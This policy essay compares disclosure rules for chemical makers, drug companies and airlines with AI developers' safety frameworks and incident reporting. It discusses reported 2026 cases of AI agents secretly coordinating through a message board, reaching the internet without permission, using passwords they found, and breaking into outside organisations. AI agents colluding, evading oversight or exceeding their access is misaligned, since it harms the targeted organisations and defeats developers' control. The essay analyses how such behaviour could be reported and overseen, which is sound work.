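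DuPont had by then bought Lubeck's old wells, and the town had new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. The company found 2.4 parts per billion of PFOA in one of the new wells. It had told the EPA's waste programme in 1990 that PFOA was in Lubeck's supply wells, but the EPA complained that this notice gave the impression that the leak had stopped and that buying the wells would keep the public safe.

DuPont later had several chances to correct the record. In 1997 the EPA requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 blood results out of its answer. In January 2000 one of its lawyers told General Electric that DuPont had considered whether to report PFOA in the environment under section 8(e) and had decided that it didn't need to. Her reasons included 3M's toxicity studies and DuPont's earlier notices about particular releases, but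 the EPA had not learned from either about the employee's baby or the tap water in people's homes.

That autumn, DuPont gave the blood and water results to lawyers who were suing it, but still not to the EPA. One of those lawyers, Robert Bilott, sent the results to the agency on 6 March 2001.

### The 2005 settlement

The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. It could seek a fine for every day that DuPont had kept quiet, and the maximum had risen from $25,000 a day to $27,500 in 1997. For the 1981 blood results alone, the agency calculated a theoretical maximum of

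(5,709 × $25,000) + (1,495 × $27,500) = $183,837,500

Nakayama explains why the EPA didn't expect to collect anything like that. No judge had ever imposed the daily maximum under section 8(e), and the judge in this case might have agreed with DuPont that the human results only confirmed what the rat studies had shown. In that event, the agency's penalty policy would have reduced the fine to about $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit capped the fine at $16.6 million or blocked it completely.

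The case over the water was even weaker, partly because of the EPA's attempt to encourage reporting. In 1991 the agency launched a Compliance Audit Program that let companies hand over old studies they should have reported and settle the violations. DuPont joined, and later claimed that the programme had waived enforcement for reports of environmental contamination. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. Nakayama conceded that the EPA might have recovered nothing for the water results, because DuPont might not have had fair notice of what it had to report.

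After the first complaint, Bilott sent the EPA blood results for 12 people who lived near the plant. They ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population. DuPont also handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the EPA found three rat studies that it said DuPont should have reported.

On 14 December 2005, EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on research into PFOA and on science teaching in local schools. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). It was the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, but less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the blood results alone. DuPont's sales that year exceeded $25 billion. The company had settled the residents' class action for far more, $107.6 million, according to WaterWorld's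 *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* (2005).

Nakayama wrote that companies had sent the EPA significantly more information about risks since the first complaint, including some that the law didn't require. He gave no figures, and he had an interest in showing that enforcement worked. But an increase is plausible, since other companies had just learned that they could be fined for every day they had failed to report an old study.

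Section 8(e) allowed the EPA to penalise DuPont for withholding information about PFOA, a chemical that no rule limited. A law that applied only to listed chemicals would not have covered it. But the EPA received the blood results only because of a private lawsuit, almost 20 years after DuPont obtained them. The sample from the Lubeck home in August 1991 had contained 3,900 parts per trillion of PFOA. The EPA set an advisory level of 70 parts per trillion for drinking water in 2016, and a binding limit of 4 in 2024.

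### When guidance becomes an exemption

Confusion over the meaning of "substantial risk" and "actual knowledge" has led some companies not to report when they should have, and others to report when they didn't need to, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015). The EPA has tried to help by publishing guidance. For example, companies need not report a study that corroborates a well-established effect unless it also shows that the effect is more serious, different in kind or present at a lower dose than people had thought.

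This exemption decided a case against Elementis, which makes chromium chemicals. In October 2002, Elementis received a study its trade group had commissioned, which linked hexavalent chromium to lung cancer among workers at four plants in the United States and Germany. The company gave the study to the EPA only in November 2008, in response to a subpoena. A judge imposed a penalty of $2,571,800, and Elementis appealed.

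The Environmental Appeals Board reversed the penalty in 2015. It said that without the guidance, the company's failure to report the new study would have violated the plain language of the statute. But the guidance exempted the study, because scientists had known for decades that hexavalent chromium caused lung cancer, and the study found a significant effect only at about 20 times the lowest dose at which an EPA study had found one.

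The decision seems right, because a company shouldn't be fined for doing what an agency's guidance allows, but the result was bad for the public. The study covered modern plants, and the judge had found its information on workers' exposure valuable. While Elementis had the study, OSHA was deciding how much hexavalent chromium workers could safely breathe. The company repeatedly criticised OSHA's reliance on the EPA's study without mentioning the one it had.

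The guidance had not influenced Elementis's decision either, because the official who decided not to report had read neither the guidance nor the statute. He thought the study contained nothing especially unexpected. The exemption still protected the company because it depended on what the study showed, not on how carefully the company had considered its duty.

### Reactions missing from a drug's label

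A drug can have rare or delayed effects that trials before approval don't reveal. The FDA therefore requires drug companies to report any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines a reaction as serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Some other events also count if a patient needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

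A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it or lists only a less severe form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis, which is inflammation of the liver. The company must quickly report any serious unexpected reaction, so the FDA doesn't have to predict what a new drug might do.

This rule is much easier to apply than section 8(e), because the company doesn't have to judge whether the risk is substantial or, in most cases, whether the drug caused the reaction. (It does have to judge causation for reports from formal studies after approval.) Under the rule, a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the reaction. After reporting, the company must investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, due every quarter for the first three years after approval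 and every year after that.

The company must have written procedures for handling these reports and keep its records for ten years. If it doesn't keep records and report as required, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug. Prosecutors can also bring charges, but the penalties have sometimes been small. In 1985, Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to failing to tell the FDA about deaths and illnesses linked to its arthritis drug Oraflex and paid a fine of $25,000.

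Experimental drugs show how difficult it is to prevent defensive over-reporting. Patients in cancer trials often fall seriously ill because of the cancer, so the FDA wants an urgent report only when there is reason to suspect the drug. According to the eCFR, the 15-day deadline runs from when the company determines that the information qualifies, which gives the company time to think but also lets a slow decision delay the report. Companies still send many reports to be safe, because they can get into trouble for missing an important one but rarely for sending useless ones. When FDA staff led by Jonathan Jarow audited 160 urgent reports from cancer trials in 2015, they judged only 22 informative.

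### Airlines must look for hazards

Section 8(e) doesn't require chemical companies to look for new risks, but American airlines have had a legal duty to do so since 2018. In February 2009, a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. Congress responded the next year by telling the FAA to require every airline to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and controlling their risks. The FAA issued its rule in 2015 and gave airlines three years to comply.

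The duty applies even if the airline is obeying every other rule. Suppose it plans to start flying to a mountain airport at night, and its planes, crews and charts meet the legal requirements. Before the first flight, the airline must still study the new operation and identify conditions that could foreseeably contribute to an accident. It might find that crews would arrive at the end of a long shift, and that the lights of a nearby road look like those of the runway. It would then have to judge how likely an accident was and how bad it could be, decide whether that risk was acceptable, and reduce it if not, perhaps by changing the schedule and briefing crews about the road.

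After the flights begin, the airline must check whether these measures are working. It has to monitor its operations, investigate incidents and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. If it finds a new hazard, it must repeat the assessment. One named executive is accountable for the whole system. In 2024 the FAA extended the rule to charter airlines, air tour operators and some aircraft manufacturers. It also required anyone covered by the rule who finds a hazard to tell the business partners who could fix it.

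An airline that skips these steps has broken a federal regulation, whether or not anything goes wrong. The FAA can fine it or, in a serious case, suspend or revoke its certificate. The airline knows the required steps in advance, so it has little reason to complain of unfair surprise. The FAA can also ask to see the airline's risk assessments at any time, so it doesn't have to wait for a death and then prove that somebody recognised the hazard.

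However, an inspector who sees that a risk assessment exists may not know whether it is any good. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had not been evaluating Southwest Airlines' risk assessments, and that the agency hadn't given them adequate guidance on how to do so. Southwest had been flying dozens of second-hand planes without confirming that they met American standards, and the FAA had let it continue after the airline rated the safety risk as low.

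## Should AI safety frameworks cover hazards nobody has listed?

US airlines have to look for hazards that no rule mentions, but AI developers mostly work from lists of specific hazards. A typical safety framework names a few kinds of catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and describes what the company will do as its models come closer to making one possible. Neither of the two frameworks that OpenAI had published by the end of May 2026 had a risk category for agents that cooperate without permission, although OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May.

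### What the frameworks name

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks most often list biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Only five developers (Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) list autonomy, loss of control or misalignment as a separate danger. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

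Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published new documents since then. The table shows these alongside the Microsoft and Meta frameworks that METR examined in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Framework | Dangers it names | How the list can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Reports every three to six months explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assesses |
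| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | A danger must pass five tests to join the list |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | OpenAI reviews it at least once a year |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Google DeepMind looks for new risks as part of its assessments |
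| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Periodic updates |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Periodic updates |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR found cyber operations among the threats in an earlier version. The new version took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. The omission matters less than it might seem because Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents and reserves this policy for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human survival. A break-in at one company would fall far below that level.

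OpenAI makes a similar division, leaving legal requirements to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger under the Preparedness Framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a separate list of dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet these criteria, and staff work on ways to measure them. In April 2025 this list included long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

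OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind made its framework apply earlier to some dangers by introducing "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that reaching one of these levels leads to an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the risk becomes critical. The change helps with dangers already on the list but doesn't add new ones. For new dangers, Google DeepMind (2025) describes "systematic risk identification" as part of its assessments, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* says the company will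 develop the framework as it identifies emerging risks.

### The lists in California and European law

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm would be large enough and would involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or evading control. Manipulating millions of voters would not by itself qualify.

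Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under Commitment 2 of the Code, they must also look for others:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office.
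2. It examines the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also looks for the source, which might be the model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use.
3. It decides which of these risks are "systemic". Roughly, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do serious damage across the EU.

The company then writes scenarios for each systemic risk and assesses it the same way as the four on the list. Under the Code, the company in the invented example would have to consider the stray login when listing possible risks, even though this near miss harmed nobody. It could also record, as a source of risk, the model's tendency to use any password it finds.

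But the company has wide discretion to decide what is systemic. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Code's requirements and California's. The framework describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research, outside experts and government agencies, and the risks identified are exactly the four the Code already specifies. OpenAI may have considered others and had good reasons for rejecting them, but the framework doesn't name any, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the company looked for other risks.

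### Three ways to deal with unlisted hazards

Under a closed list, a company has duties only for the listed dangers, and usually only above some level of harm or capability. SB 53's reporting rule works this way.

A framework can list specific hazards and also require the company to look for others and assess what it finds. The EU Code is the clearest example in AI, and airlines' safety management systems are based on the same idea.

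An open trigger requires a company to report anything that passes a general test, whatever the subject. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps to show what this test would require:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the belief is true ÷ how likely it is if the belief is false)

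Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a company's models habitually use passwords they find, and that a login like the one in the invented example is 20 times as likely if the models have this habit. One report would raise the officials' estimate from 5% to about 51%. A second, independent report would raise it to about 95%, and a third to 99.8%. Officials would therefore learn far more from each of the first two reports than from the third.

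The company's engineers might have seen the habit dozens of times and already be 99% sure of it, so none of these logins would surprise them. An open trigger therefore works only if companies judge an event by what outsiders know. That is difficult because the engineers may have forgotten that anyone would find the behaviour strange.

### The three designs in practice

The July 2026 intrusion fits the subjects on existing lists quite well. It was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both cyber offence and loss of control. But a closed list that names the right subject can still fail if the harm threshold is too high, as it was in California.

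The message board that appeared in May is closer to a hazard that nobody had listed. OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control describe how well a model works on its own, deceives people and evades monitoring, but none mentions agents working together. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal ones only in some cases. The research model behind most of the attack was meant for a small number of OpenAI staff. A longer list of hazards would not have helped if it didn't apply to that model.

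A search duty might have helped, depending on when the search took place. Agents posted the first message on 12 May and began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 60 days later. If a company reviews its list every T days, and the date of the review has nothing to do with the incident, the chance that a review falls within those 60 days is

60 / T

for any T of 60 or more. That gives about 16% for a yearly review, 33% for one every six months and 66% for one every three months. The reviewers would also have to hear about the board from the team that saw it, and recognise that it mattered. OpenAI's incident leaders failed to do so in early July, even with a compromised server in front of them.

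Under an open trigger, OpenAI should have reported the message board in May. Agents meant to work separately had invented a way to communicate, and few people outside the company knew that they might. The trigger would also have covered the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, because it was a security failure.

The stray login is a less clear case. Early in 2026, officials would have learned something new from it. By December, after the disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, nobody following the subject would be surprised that a model had used a password it found. If forty copies of one test produced the same login, the last 39 would add little because they aren't independent evidence.

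| | Message board, May 2026 | Intrusion, July 2026 | Stray login | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Missed | Right subject, too little harm | Missed | Very little |
| List with a search duty | Caught if a review came in time and staff passed on what they saw | Considered at the next review | Considered if the engineer records it | Some, mostly inside the company |
| Open trigger | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable while the behaviour is still news | A lot, unless companies group similar events |

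An open trigger could produce an enormous number of reports, but the number could be manageable if companies reported each kind of behaviour only once. Anthropic's search of its records in September 2026 picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If an official could read and check three notices an hour for 1,600 hours a year, the agency would need about 1,900 officials to read one notice for each transcript within a year. If companies instead sent one notice for each kind of behaviour, and five developers each sent 20 a week, the total would be 5,200 a year, slightly more than one official could read. The agency would need other staff to investigate the interesting ones.

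### Why a list is always out of date

Developers keep changing their own lists of hazards. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states in March 2025 and rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Frequent revision probably means that a company is paying attention. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but California's four categories of reportable incident will stay the same until the legislature changes them.

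OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that a list of hazards depends on who writes it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. In May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must assess. OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind about the danger, since the newer framework still describes its approach as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing before it.

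A more serious problem is the requirement that a danger be measurable. This makes sense for a threshold, since a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a line that nobody can measure, but nobody has built a test for a danger that has only just appeared. Fifteen months before the July intrusion, OpenAI's staff had thought of something close to it when they put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards on the waiting list. But a danger on this list did not bring the same duties as one that OpenAI tracked.

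OpenAI's incident categories did not fit its agents' behaviour, and it now plans to audit its models for failures that its existing tests might miss. Its internal response plan also defines an incident more broadly than the reporting laws do. OpenAI has therefore accepted that it needs to look broadly for problems internally, but there is still disagreement about how much of what it finds outsiders should see.

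*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence for later laws. A closed list of hazards serves that purpose poorly because it mostly produces evidence about dangers lawmakers had already thought of.

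### The case for precision

The Frontier Model Forum wants laws to define reportable incidents narrowly enough that every company applies the definition the same way. If each developer decides for itself what is "unexpected", one may report every odd login while another reports only break-ins. Their totals would then reflect how each company interprets the rule more than how its models behave. The Forum also wants the companies that must file the reports to help write the definitions. These companies know best what their records can show, but they also have an interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short.

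The Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only three things: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says that the agreement led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but its brief gives no examples or figures. The capabilities covered by the agreement include "model autonomy", so the message board would arguably have qualified, but the agreement is voluntary and did not require OpenAI to share the warning.

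An open trigger could also be unfair. After a disaster, investigators can usually find an earlier oddity that looks like an obvious warning, even though hundreds of similar ones led to no harm. If the law punished companies for failing to report such oddities, they would report everything or keep fewer records. Employers make the same complaint about the general duty clause, but OSHA at least has to prove that somebody recognised the hazard.

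Companies that report openly may also suffer for it. Arnold and Llerena, who favour broader reporting, acknowledge that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. The Forum's fear that reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing information therefore seems reasonable, especially if officials can use a report to impose a fine.

Lists of hazards are less precise than they appear. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. Both approaches are reasonable ways to handle uncertainty, but two careful companies could classify the same model differently.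 A rule about whether a test model reached the internet would be easier to apply than many of the current thresholds.

### Light notices, regular summaries and revisable lists

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice about a wide range of events and a full account of only the few most serious ones. This answers much of the complaint that reporting is too burdensome. Suppose a notice takes two hours to write and a full investigation takes 400. A company that sent 100 notices and carried out two investigations a year would spend 1,000 hours on them. Fully investigating all 102 events would take 40,800 hours.

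But a short notice is useful only if somebody follows it up. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew far more than such a notice would have contained, and they let the test continue. An official reading two sentences about agents posting notes on a software server might well have taken no action either. The agency would have been more likely to follow up if it had received a similar notice in May, or one from another developer.

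Regular summaries would reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena would let companies group similar events and remove identifying details. They also cite METR's argument that reporting on a fixed schedule avoids the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. In a hypothetical quarterly summary, a company might report that its models used a password nobody gave them in 43 of 200,000 test runs, and that 40 of those 43 runs were copies of a single test. Officials would learn that this happened in about one run in 4,650 and that one badly built test accounted for most of the cases.

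Summaries are good for tracking known behaviour, but they could easily make a new kind hard to notice. The first message board would have been a single entry under "other". A sensible form would therefore require a sentence or two about each entry in that row. Summaries can also arrive too late. Officials who received a quarterly report at the end of September would have learned nothing about July that they hadn't already read in the news. Companies would still need to report some events within days.

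Lawmakers could regulate how companies look for dangers instead of defining what they must report. Regulators can check whether a company carried out a search, whom it consulted and whether it considered recent near misses. Anthropic's policy similarly commits it to stating in its reports the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. The weakness of this approach is that a company can produce a poor assessment, as Southwest Airlines did. Publishing the risks that a company considered and rejected, with reasons, would make a superficial search easier to spot. This would be little burden on the company, although it might have to keep a few entries secret to avoid giving attackers ideas.

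Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency revise the list of reportable events, which would help it keep up with new hazards. But revisions take time, and the agency can't add a hazard it has never heard of. It would still need a way for companies to report events not yet on the list.

These proposals would therefore work better together than alone. The demanding duties and the fines could apply to a short list of hazards. For everything else, a company could send a brief notice after certain events that engineers can check for, such as a test model reaching the internet, using a password nobody gave it or exchanging messages with agents that should be working separately. The form would also have space for other staff concerns, and the company would face no fine for an honest misjudgement about what to put there. The agency could use these notices to decide what to add to the list. This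 arrangement would probably have alerted officials to the message board in May, while keeping the Forum's narrow definitions for the reports that could lead to a penalty.

A promise not to fine a company for a misjudged notice would not remove all the risk of reporting candidly, because a customer could still sue and a senator could still demand documents. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality for this reason, but they also want agencies to warn the public and vulnerable companies when necessary. An agency that might issue such warnings can't promise complete secrecy, so it would have to decide in advance which details it might release.

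### The weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep payments, passwords and private messages secret. This danger was outside the usual lists. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

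The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". These discoveries are separate from the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those papers describes a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the main US standards.

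Cyber offence is on most developers' lists, but the thresholds describe what a model can do for an attacker. With a cryptographic weakness, the knowledge itself is the hazard. It would remain a hazard if the company deleted the model, and another laboratory could discover the weakness independently. The discovery also need not have involved any of the events that California requires developers to report, such as a death or a model deceiving its developer. A search duty might have led the company to assess the problem at its next review, whereas an open trigger would have required it to report the discovery promptly, since few facts could change officials' understanding of the risks more.

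An ordinary incident report might have made matters worse, though. Everyone who reads about an unpatched weakness could leak it, and a state emergency agency can do little to replace the world's encryption. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government should often take the lead on national security, because states lack the expertise and resources. An open trigger would need a separate, secure reporting route for discoveries like these.

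The case supports the Forum's view that companies will sometimes brief officials even when no law requires it. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. The request may have been reasonable, but another company might now hesitate to tell the government about a discovery it wants to keep working on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

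The companies also had better reasons to speak up than they would have after most incidents, because the weaknesses were in methods that other people had designed, and finding them showed how capable the companies' models had become. Reporting their own failures is harder. In July, OpenAI promptly told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software, but it did not reveal until 26 August that its own staff had seen the message board in May.

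## What happens after a report is filed

If the company reports the stray login to a public agency, an official has to decide how urgent the report is, and somebody has to find out why the model could reach the server. The agency may then need to warn other companies with the same weakness and, months later, check that the repair worked. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agency able to receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them. It advises building that capacity alongside any duty to report.

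### From a dead bird to a safer airport

Reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, a much more ordinary hazard, go through all these steps. Pilots, air traffic controllers and airport staff reported 22,372 such collisions in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). Most did no damage, but a large bird can wreck an engine.

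Specialists from the Department of Agriculture check the reports and remove duplicates. Airport staff can send feathers and other remains for species identification to a Smithsonian laboratory, which handled 6,742 civil aviation cases that year. The species matters because heavier birds do more damage. Among the 33 species that aircraft hit most often, each extra 100 grams of body weight raised the chance of damage by about one percentage point.

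These findings help airports decide which animals to keep away. Many have stopped Canada geese from feeding and nesting nearby. The species ranks 15th among birds struck since 1990 but only 26th for 2024 alone, even though its population more than doubled between 1990 and 2018. The FAA thinks the airports' efforts probably explain the lower ranking.

The same records show that below 1,500 feet, the rate of damaging bird strikes at passenger airports has not risen since 2000, even though most large bird species have become more numerous. The work is failing above that height, where airport staff can do little and the rate has risen significantly.

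An AI agency would find it harder to check a repair, because it couldn't wait for thousands more break-ins to see whether the repair worked and would have to ask for a test instead. In the invented example, closing the faulty network path wouldn't change the model's tendencies, so an investigator could leave a fake password in the rebuilt sandbox and see what the model does with it.

### Investigators who cannot punish

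An agency that can fine a company can usually also order repairs, but people tell it less. This is why pilots in the United States send confidential reports to NASA rather than the FAA. A separate agency, the NTSB, investigates serious accidents.

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine a company or write safety rules. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. The board is also free to criticise the FAA, whereas a regulator that investigates an accident in its own industry may have to judge its own mistakes.

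The board has only a few hundred employees, so it relies on the companies involved for technical help. An aircraft manufacturer can send engineers to examine the wreckage, but the board writes the analysis and decides what to publish. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about the investigation of a panel that had blown off one of its planes. In response, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

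The board can't give orders, so it has to persuade. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board publicly rates the answer and can keep pressing for years. In July 1996, fuel vapour exploded in a tank on TWA Flight 800 and killed all 230 people on board. That December the board recommended making airliners' fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA did not require this until July 2008, partly because industry advisers had judged the equipment too expensive.

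Governments could divide the work on AI in the same way. An independent board would investigate the worst incidents and publish the causes, while a regulator decided what companies had to change. The board would need the power to demand records, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence. For something as small as the stray login, a quick warning to other developers would do more good than a full investigation by the board, because accident investigations often take a year or more and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

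### Where AI reports go now

No existing recipient of AI reports combines the NTSB's independence with its power to demand evidence.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do next | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of some risk assessments | Review reports and pass them to other parts of government | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
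| EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Demand documents, test the model and require changes | Whatever the Office chooses to publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, from member companies | Share them with other members | General updates on the programme |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly incidents already in the news | Catalogue them for researchers and engineers | Nearly everything |

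California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer and lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. But the law doesn't let the Office demand a company's records. Only the attorney general can seek fines, but the Office isn't a fully neutral recipient because it may pass reports to other state agencies.

The first yearly summary of reports filed under SB 53 may contain very little. The law's reporting duty apparently didn't cover the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the summary could omit all three and still accurately describe the reports that developers had to file.

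The Office might learn more from the summaries SB 53 requires large developers to send it of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A developer could use a summary to mention a worrying tendency before it caused an incident, although the law's high bar for catastrophe gives the developer a reason to leave it out.

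In November 2026, Singer and colleagues listed how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, has since joined the Office.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. If a report suggests that a model is dangerous, the Office can test the model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the Office is part of the European Commission, which can also fine the company, so the company's lawyers will probably read every sentence of a report before it is filed. The Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) wrote in June that nobody had yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale under either the European or the Californian law.

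The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025 avoids the threat of fines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

The Forum sensibly limited the agreement to three kinds of information so that warnings would reach the teams able to act on them. The narrow membership is a bigger problem, because neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part in the pilot, and their models may have the same faults. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers. Outsiders also can't check whether a member acted on a warning it received.

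Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and began work on it in 2018, hoping companies and governments would collect and share cases too. By 2026 this had not happened as he had hoped, which he blames mainly on fear of lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were pending.

McGregor suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This would improve each company's products, but its competitors would learn nothing. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have experience of collecting and sharing data on software flaws. That approach would suit the Hugging Face intrusion, but it might have missed the message board in May, which fitted neither OpenAI's safety category nor its security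 category.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "safety incident" and "security incident" and seek a way to establish federal reporting. For now, the database contains few of the incidents that companies don't disclose, so its totals depend on what journalists and others notice as well as on how AI systems behave.

Some incidents may also cross borders. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether the channel works. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened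 in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries had agreed in 2008 to set up a hotline.

### The outside review of OpenAI

The closest equivalent to an NTSB investigation in AI so far took place by invitation. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine its models' behavior in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it took no payment, but that OpenAI gave it free use of about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models.

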